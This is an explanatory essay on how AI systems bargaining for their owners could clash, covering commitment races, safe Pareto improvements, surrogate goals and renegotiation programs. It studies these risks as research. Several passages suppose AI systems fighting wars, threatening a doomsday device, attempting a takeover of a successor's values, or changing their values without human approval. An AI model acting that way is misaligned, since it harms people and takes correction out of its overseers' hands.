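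The parties can do better still if they can agree on less efficient settlements. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers programs that can reach binding agreements but whose owners disagree about what is fair. It suggests that a party accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other party gets less than it would under the bargain the first party considers fair. Party 2 would then let party 1 have almost 4, and party 1 would let party 2 have almost 3. The settlement is close to (4, 3), which wastes some of the available gain but avoids the fight. If only the two original proposals are available, the parties can get the same expected payoffs from a lottery that gives (6, 3) with probability 1/3, (4, 4) with probability 1/2 and no agreement with probability 1/6.

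### The race to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents might misuse an ability to commit. As in Schelling's examples, an agent that looks only at the consequences of its actions will give in to a credible commitment it learns about before making its own. Each party therefore wants to commit early, even though both would benefit if they first learned more about the world and each other.

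"Early" here refers to what each agent has learned so far rather than to time. An agent that can predict a commitment may give in to it before anyone has made it.

In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies after thinking briefly about game theory. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war. In the standard example, they would demand 6 and 3.6, and both would get nothing because they disagree over 0.6 units of party 2's payoff.

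Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could fall into this problem, because they have an incentive to commit early, before they are wise enough to foresee it. Even if people rarely carry out devastating threats, AI systems might behave differently, because a program can change its own code, whereas people cannot easily bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo also thinks reputation might restrain AI systems less than it restrains people, and he points out that people do fight costly wars, especially when there is no authority over them. He holds these claims tentatively and is not certain that the problem is big.

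More careful agents could avoid some of these mistakes by committing to whatever a wiser version of themselves would have chosen, which would leave room for possibilities they had not yet considered. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that this solves only part of the problem. Even a party that has considered every possibility may not want its demand to depend on the other party's, because the other could then gain by demanding more.

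### A model without forced simultaneity

DiGiovanni developed this point in June 2026 in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. His model resembles Tennenholtz's, but the parties choose when to commit and what to learn beforehand. Time T is the first moment when both know which single program the other has committed to.

- Before T, each party can commit itself to a program or to some limit on its choice of program. It can also open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities.
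- After T, the programs state their demands and what each party will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the parties divide the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, both parties carry out their fallbacks, which may mean conflict.

For instance, a program could demand everything if it can prove the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on half. An agent can also commit in stages, perhaps by first handing its later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.

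In the model, all commitments are fully credible and neither party has private information. Reputation and the choices of the people who build the systems are left out. DiGiovanni does not expect private information or imperfect credibility to change which remedies are most promising. By excluding them, he isolates the question of why agents who can verify commitments and have no secrets would make incompatible demands.

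### How attempts to coordinate can fail

DiGiovanni's later post *Taboo “equilibrium”* examines three ways to make the demands match. In the simplest, party 2 reads party 1's program, perhaps on a server that both trust, before choosing its own. It can then avoid a clash by adapting to party 1's demand.

But party 1 can prepare for this. A party that looks first probably intends to adapt, so party 1 may write a program that demands 8 if party 2 looked and only 4 if it did not. If programs cannot contain such a clause, party 1 can watch the server and bind itself to 8 as soon as party 2 has looked.

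Party 2 would then get 2 if it looked at party 1's program. If it instead commits itself to demanding 4 without looking, it gets 4 when party 1's program leaves it that much and nothing otherwise. It therefore prefers not to look if it thinks the probability of getting 4 is above 1/2. Party 1 can reason the same way about party 2's program, and if neither looks, they may commit themselves to incompatible demands.

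Party 2 could instead commit itself without looking but let its program adjust. The program might demand 4 and fall back to 3 if the first demands clash. This too gives party 1 a reason to ask for more, since party 1 gains if a clash makes the program lower its demand. If party 2 expects party 1 to exploit the adjustment, party 2 may leave it out and accept the risk of conflict.

Random refusal avoids this problem because party 1 gains nothing by demanding more. But it helps party 2 only if party 1 adjusts its demand in response. Suppose that with probability s, party 1 has already committed itself to demanding 6 without looking at party 2's policy. Otherwise, it will ask for 4 if party 2 refuses unfair demands at random and for 6 if party 2 accepts everything. Random refusal then gives party 2 about 2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 2s, while always accepting gives it 3, so random refusal is better only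 if s is below 1/2. If most counterparts have committed themselves in this way, party 2 will refuse many of them without changing what they ask for.

The model treats a clash as all or nothing, but a commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests gradual penalties. Suppose two parties each insist on 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Without the second penalty, a party could demand 70% at no risk. It would keep at least 49% whatever happened, and all 70% if the other asked for only 30%.

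However, a party may refuse to take part in such a scheme. Suppose party 1 expects about 4 from the (4, 3) compromise. It thinks that without the compromise, party 2 will accept a demand for 6 with probability q, so holding out is worth 6q. If q is above 2/3, party 1 prefers to keep the threat of a full conflict, because that threat makes party 2 give in. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how the parties bargain without leaving any of them worse off, are meant to soften conflict without this drawback.

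The remaining way to coordinate relies on the parties reasoning alike. DiGiovanni objects that agents who share a decision theory may not share a decision procedure, meaning the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. They may also have different evidence when they commit themselves. If these differences lead one party to favour the Nash solution and the other to favour equal gains, the parties will clash, however small the differences are.

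Competition may not eliminate such differences, because how well a bargaining procedure works depends on whom one bargains with. A system that has mostly met partners who back down will learn a different lesson from one that has mostly met partners who fight.

DiGiovanni argues that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, even between agents with very good tools for commitment. He does not claim that clashes are inevitable or that risking a damaging conflict is rational.

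### Whether to expect an equilibrium

Tennenholtz's theorem concerns equilibria, in which each party's program is a best reply to the program the other actually submits. DiGiovanni thinks researchers should not assume that AI bargainers will reach one. The range of possible programs is very large, so each party will be uncertain about the other's. A party may also choose to stay uncertain, because learning the other's program could leave it with a worse deal.

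This affects how often we should expect conflict. The demand game had an equilibrium in which party 1 chose between demands of 4 and 6, party 2 chose between 3 and 4, and they clashed one time in twelve. Now suppose that each thinks the other will make its lower demand with probability 0.8. Party 1 expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 from the high demand, which beats a certain 4. Party 2 expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which beats a certain 3. Both make the high demand and clash every time, because each responds sensibly to a mistaken belief about the other.

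Defenders of equilibrium can reply that capable agents would have better beliefs because they could study each other's past behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be a poor guide to the current bargain. The other party acted on beliefs it has since revised, perhaps when much less was at stake or when some authority could intervene. The data do not determine how a forecaster should extrapolate from those cases.

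Another reply is that a rational agent can predict another by asking what it would do in the other's place. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that rational agents fall into several groups that reason differently, and that each agent can accurately predict only members of its own group. He answers the claim that behaviour fits equilibrium models in practice by saying that people regularly depart from these models in games much simpler than this one.

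He proposes that researchers instead ask what each party might believe about the other and which choice would look best given those beliefs. He follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treated other agents' choices as facts about an uncertain world, like the weather. The method yields less definite predictions than a bargaining solution. It also requires evidence about what AI systems would believe, which is hard to obtain before the systems exist.

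In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he thinks others are too confident when they infer this from the agents' intelligence or ability to commit.

### The assumptions behind the dispute

Much of the optimistic case depends on which commitments the parties can verify. Proving that a program will never accept less than 4 is simpler than proving that it will accept 3 with a probability just under 2/3. The second proof requires a random draw that the other party can check, and a guarantee that party 2 will fight after an unlucky draw even though accepting 3 would be better than getting nothing. A party's promise that it would have made the same demand in other circumstances is even harder to check, because those circumstances never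 arise. If AI systems learn to make rigid commitments credible before flexible ones, they could for a while be more prone to conflict than systems that cannot commit at all.

Modern AI systems are also harder to inspect than the short copy-checking programs in Tennenholtz's proofs, because reading a neural network's parameters does not reveal how it will bargain. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what happens inside such networks, among the things AI systems might need to verify each other's commitments. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that AI systems' opacity makes information failures especially likely in a conflict between AI and humanity. The same opacity would make it harder for two AI systems to trust each other's commitments.

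In Tennenholtz's game, the players submit their programs at the same time, so no player can see another's program before choosing their own or gain an advantage by committing first. A trusted intermediary could reproduce this by collecting sealed programs and opening them together. This would remove the incentive to commit before thinking, but the programs could still contain incompatible demands.

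If the parties can verify complex commitments and have time to prepare them, the outcome depends mainly on what each party expects the others to do. An agent that expects most others to punish unfair demands has little to gain from making them, and its restraint confirms what others expect, while an agent that expects most others to back down will demand more. Either pattern can sustain itself, and high intelligence alone does not determine which one a group of AI systems would start from.

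### States and firms that delegate

Governments and companies may let AI systems bargain on their behalf long before the systems have aims of their own. A system that pursues its owner's interests can also pursue its owner's idea of a fair division, which other owners may not share. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, therefore argues that aligning each system with its owner is not enough to address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure. He also thinks developers cannot safely leave the problem to the systems, because developers are better placed to coordinate than more far-sighted successors would be.

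Acting early can help because the parties may not yet know who will be stronger. Suppose two firms will face the standard example, each is equally likely to be party 1, and each measures its utility on the same scale in either position. The Nash solution then gives each firm an expected utility of (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5, and the egalitarian solution gives each 4. Both firms prefer the Nash solution, and both would like a rule that selects (8, 2) even better, since it gives each 5. Once they know their positions, party 2 prefers the egalitarian solution and their interests conflict. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while they are still uncertain in this way, and AI systems that can commit themselves help to enforce the deal.

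Torges writes that developers could build either a single joint system or separate, compatible systems. He considers a joint system preferable from an altruistic point of view but sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate ones. Separate systems would need compatible standards for dividing gains, or at least a compatible way to handle clashes between standards. DiGiovanni mentions that developers could write strong norms of impartiality into the document that specifies how a model should behave, and let others audit it. A published norm of simply making concessions would encourage others to demand more, for the same reason that a program with an automatic fallback does.

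An AI system can commit its owner only to the extent that the owner can't interfere with it. If a government can switch off its negotiating system or replace it after a clash, the other side has to predict what officials will do as well as what the program will do. Keeping that power lets officials stop a conflict that their system has started. But it also weakens the conditional commitments that were meant to prevent the conflict, because the other side can't be sure that officials will let the system carry them out.

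## Making disagreement less costly: safe Pareto improvements

Parties who cannot rule out incompatible demands could try to make a clash less harmful, for example by agreeing beforehand to settle it with a contest instead of a war. But negotiators who have less to fear from a breakdown may take more risks, and the extra breakdowns can cancel the whole benefit.

This happens in the demand game where party 1 chose between demands of 4 and 6, party 2 chose between 3 and 4, and a clash left both with nothing. Suppose a clash now leads to a contest worth (1, 1). Party 1 is indifferent between its two demands only if party 2 demands 3 with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. Party 2 is likewise indifferent only if party 1 demands 4 with probability 2/3. The probability of a clash rises from 1/12 to 2/15, and the expected payoffs remain (4, 3).

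Making conflict less harmful can also change the terms of a deal, even between parties who always reach one. Under the Nash solution, moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves the agreement from (6, 3) to (5.5, 3.25). Party 1 would therefore oppose the change, even though it makes disagreement less bad for both parties.

### Bargaining as if nothing had changed

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, where each party delegates a game to a representative. By default, the parties would tell their representatives to play the game as well as they can. They could instead agree to rule out some strategies and have the representatives pursue different utilities. Such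 instructions are an SPI if no party does worse than under the default, however the representatives would have played the original game.

A common form of safe Pareto improvement makes conflict milder while the parties bargain as if it were still as bad as before. Suppose the parties agree on (6, 3) two-thirds of the time and otherwise reach an impasse worth (0, 0), for expected payoffs of (4, 2). They then replace the impasse with a contest worth (1, 1). If their demands and the risk of impasse stay the same, each party's expected payoff rises by 1/3, to (4.33, 2.33). If they instead bargained harder, party 1 would be worse off than before the change if the risk of impasse rose above 0.4, and party 2 if it rose above 0.5.

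The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of a simulated war in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems make the same demands as they otherwise would, but if their talks fail, they simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

Parties may be unable to agree on one outcome in advance if they expect different outcomes without an agreement. For example, if party 1 expects (6, 3) and party 2 expects (4, 4), no single agreement gives both what they expect. They may also exaggerate their expectations to get a better deal. An SPI avoids this dispute because the parties do not have to agree on what would have happened without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who has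 to choose which of two games the players will play.

### Surrogate goals

A party can also make conflict less harmful by changing what its own representative cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal meant to attract threats. For instance, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements.

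Alice can now threaten to burn the money. Burning it costs her the same as the advertisements, and the threat is just as likely to make the agent give in, but carrying it out does Bob no harm. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent refuses such threats 40% of the time. If Alice always carries out the threats that are refused, the surrogate goal saves Bob $400 on average without making Alice worse off. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her bargaining position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed payment to leave him alone.

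If the two threats are equally effective and equally expensive, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal so that, for example, a threat to burn $95 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. This difference can also compensate Alice for the risk that the agent will not respond as Bob claims.

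Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money in the same way as to an ordinary threat. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning a model on examples and using a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better.

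1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that Alice would otherwise have made.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information that the threat is harmless. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' decisions by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The change was about 9% for fine-tuned models and over 10% for models that received the simple prompt and answered without reasoning first.

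These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. GPT-3.5 often declined to rewrite the threats, so the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. More importantly, nobody played Alice, so the experiments provide evidence that a model can respond appropriately to surrogate threats, but not that an opponent would believe this and switch to making them.

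### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when each party would choose an SPI for its own benefit. The parties submit programs that can read each other, as in Tennenholtz's model. A renegotiation program contains a default program, the one the party would otherwise have submitted.

1. If the other party's program cannot renegotiate, the renegotiation program runs its default.
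2. If both can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, each proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both parties.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise they carry out the result of the defaults.

In an extreme example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands as before, but when these prove incompatible, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without the device, so the two systems still fight but avoid the worst outcome.

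If each program proposes only one outcome, the original dispute can return in step 3, with party 1 proposing (6, 3) and party 2 proposing (4, 4). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program submit a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both parties.

### The Pareto meet minimum

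Suppose that the only efficient outcomes are (6, 3) and (4, 4), that the parties can also waste any part of these payoffs, and that incompatible demands lead to (0, 0). Party 1's worst payoff in an efficient outcome is 4, and party 2's is 3. The pair (4, 3) is called the Pareto meet minimum, a name DiGiovanni and colleagues take from Matthew Rabin's work. They show that, under certain assumptions, each party gets at least its payoff in this pair.

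Party 1 adds to its set the outcomes in which it gets at least 4 and party 2 gets exactly 3. Party 2 adds those in which it gets at least 3 and party 1 gets exactly 4. The two additions have only (4, 3) in common, so the parties can fall back on that outcome instead of (0, 0).

Party 1 has a reason to make this offer because the fallback gives party 2 only 3, the same as party 2 would get by surrendering completely and accepting (6, 3). If party 1 offered a fallback worth more than 3 to party 2, party 2 might refuse (6, 3) to get it.

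This compromise lets party 1 keep demanding 6 and settle for 4 only after a clash, unlike the (4, 3) compromise in the previous section. If party 2 gives in with probability q, party 1's expected payoff rises from 6q to 6q + 4(1 − q), provided q stays the same.

The outcomes a party adds to its set must depend on the other party's program. Suppose party 2's program would have accepted (5, 2). If party 1 always included (4, 3) in its set, the selection rule might choose that instead, and party 1 would get 4 instead of 5. Party 1 should therefore add (4, 3) only when it would otherwise get at most 4.

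The result also depends on what the parties believe about each other.

- If the programs do not renegotiate with each other, the other party's program treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat its default.
- If a party adds the outcomes described above, the other party's program does not withdraw any outcome that it would otherwise have accepted.

Under these assumptions, neither party expects to lose by making its additions. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a party makes its additions if it expects to do equally well with or without them. The result holds even if each party is badly wrong about what the other will demand, so it does not require a Nash equilibrium.

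The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is compared with surrender. In the full standard example, the efficient outcomes run from (0, 6) to (8, 2), so the Pareto meet minimum is only (0, 2). If disagreement is worth (0, 0), party 1 gains nothing from the guarantee. If disagreement means a war worth (−10, −10), the guarantee leaves party 1 at least 10 units better off and party 2 at least 12.

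### Why some waste can remain

Suppose the parties can also toss a coin between (6, 3) and (4, 4), which is worth (5, 3.5). Both would prefer this to (4, 3). But if party 1 thinks party 2's program will probably accept (6, 3) during renegotiation, it will not want to add (5, 3.5) to its set, because the selection rule might then choose the coin toss. Party 2 may leave it out for the same reason, hoping for (4, 4). If both are wrong, they end up with (4, 3).

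More rounds of renegotiation may not help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate repeatedly, starting each round from the result of the last. They prove that, for any number of rounds, there are beliefs under which the parties improve the outcome in every round but still finish arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum. Under these beliefs, each party makes only tiny concessions because it expects the other to give way almost completely by the end. Parties with other beliefs can do better, but no higher guarantee holds for all the beliefs the theorem allows.

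### Will the parties accept the same improvement?

An SPI is guaranteed to be safe only if the parties use the same strategies they would have used without it, and knowing about the SPI can change those strategies. In the demand game, if a clash results in (4, 3), party 1 can demand 6 without risk, since it gets 6 if party 2 demands 3 and 4 otherwise, whereas demanding 4 gives it only 4. Party 2 can demand 4 without risk for the same reason. If both make the higher demand, they always clash and get (4, 3), which is no better than their expected payoffs when a clash left them with nothing. If party 2 would otherwise have backed down and accepted (6, 3), party 1 is 2 units worse off than without the SPI.

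Whether party 1 should refuse to take part depends on timing. If the parties choose their programs simultaneously, a refusal cannot change party 2's demand of 4, so if party 1 demands 6, it gets 4 by taking part and 0 by refusing. If party 1 can announce its refusal first, however, party 2 may return to demanding 3.

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two assurances a party might want before taking part. Participation independence means that the other party makes the same demand it would make if this party did not take part. Foreknowledge independence means that the other party makes the same demand it would make if it had known in advance that this party would not take part. Party 2's program in this example satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The agenda describes participation independence as sufficient in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model,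 given their assumptions about beliefs, but leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is needed in general.

The agenda lists several other unresolved conditions.

- The published results assume that the parties commit themselves independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not need this assumption, but the Center wants to check this more carefully.
- A party that rejects SPIs might bargain harder against anyone who uses them. Such a party may prefer to rely on crude information about its opponents, because it fears that they could exploit a more detailed response.
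- Each party has to verify how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. Otherwise, it cannot be sure that its willingness to renegotiate has not led to a higher demand.

The published renegotiation program also has a flaw, which the agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The program offers the fallback to any program that can renegotiate over sets, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. This gives the other party a reason to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted, contrary to the second assumption about beliefs. Withholding the offer from parties that do this would probably solve the problem, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that the revised program works.

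An SPI that both parties prefer to their default may still not be the best choice for either. Bob, for instance, might do better by committing his agent to refuse all threats than by giving it a surrogate goal. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical case for SPIs. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close it by allowing a party to add renegotiation to any program it might consider, including one that refuses all threats.

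### Checking that the parties bargain as promised

It is hard to verify that someone is bargaining as if a harmless contest were a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that delegating to a representative with altered utilities requires a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions, which seems unattainable if people make those decisions in their heads. They therefore study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happened.

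One such method is a token game. The players write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them simultaneously. The choices have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed to carrying out a particular outcome for each combination.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this with a game of chicken in which player 2 can also concede outright. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it never concedes by default.

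| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Only player 1 dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

The last three token outcomes come from having player 2 concede and player 1 pay player 2 3, 5 or 4 units. If both players dare in the token game, a lottery makes both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the token game differs from the original only in the unit and zero point of utility. If the players treat such games alike, they will make the same choices in both, and neither can end up worse off than in the original game.

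A token game cannot help if the players might reach either of two different efficient outcomes in the original game, such as (6, 3) and (4, 4). Both outcomes must keep their payoffs, because improving either for one party would hurt the other. But a change of unit and origin that preserves two different payoffs for a party preserves all of that party's payoffs, so conflict stays at (0, 0). Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the ability to destroy utility does not remove this obstacle.

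If the parties can transfer utility, an outside investor can sometimes help them avoid the loss from conflict. Suppose two parties are dividing $10, but a third of the time their demands clash and they lose the whole sum. They could agree that when their demands clash, the $10 goes to the investor instead of being lost. If the investor is risk-neutral and knows how often they clash, this claim is worth $3.33 to it. The parties can sell the claim in advance and split the price equally. Each then receives an extra $1.67 whatever happens, so their incentives in the negotiation do not change. The investor must be unable to influence the talks, since it profits if they fail. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, if the parties can make such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

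### Commitments that come too early

Parties can also lose the option of using an SPI. For example, an AI system that irrevocably commits itself to fight a real war if refused cannot later substitute a simulated one.

The order of commitments may be especially important for surrogate goals. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides which demands to refuse, it has a reason to avoid provoking Alice, because it cares about the money she might burn. If Bob decides which demands to refuse before the agent adopts the goal, knowing that her threats will be harmless to him, he has no such reason. He might then tell the agent to refuse everything, and Alice would have no reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of his business.

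Rules written for other purposes could cause similar problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who prohibit an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had already wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI system cannot check in with humans.

The Center thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but that the risk of losing this option is large enough to study. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or reject one because they misunderstand the other party's incentives. It will also test whether models understand SPIs and whether they are overconfident about questions experts still dispute. It plans to start with simple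 conversations, then move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other agents.

The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems. Training models to avoid these failures could also backfire, for example by making them delay commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement. The Center therefore plans to focus on specific errors of reasoning and judgement rather than on how models bargain in general.
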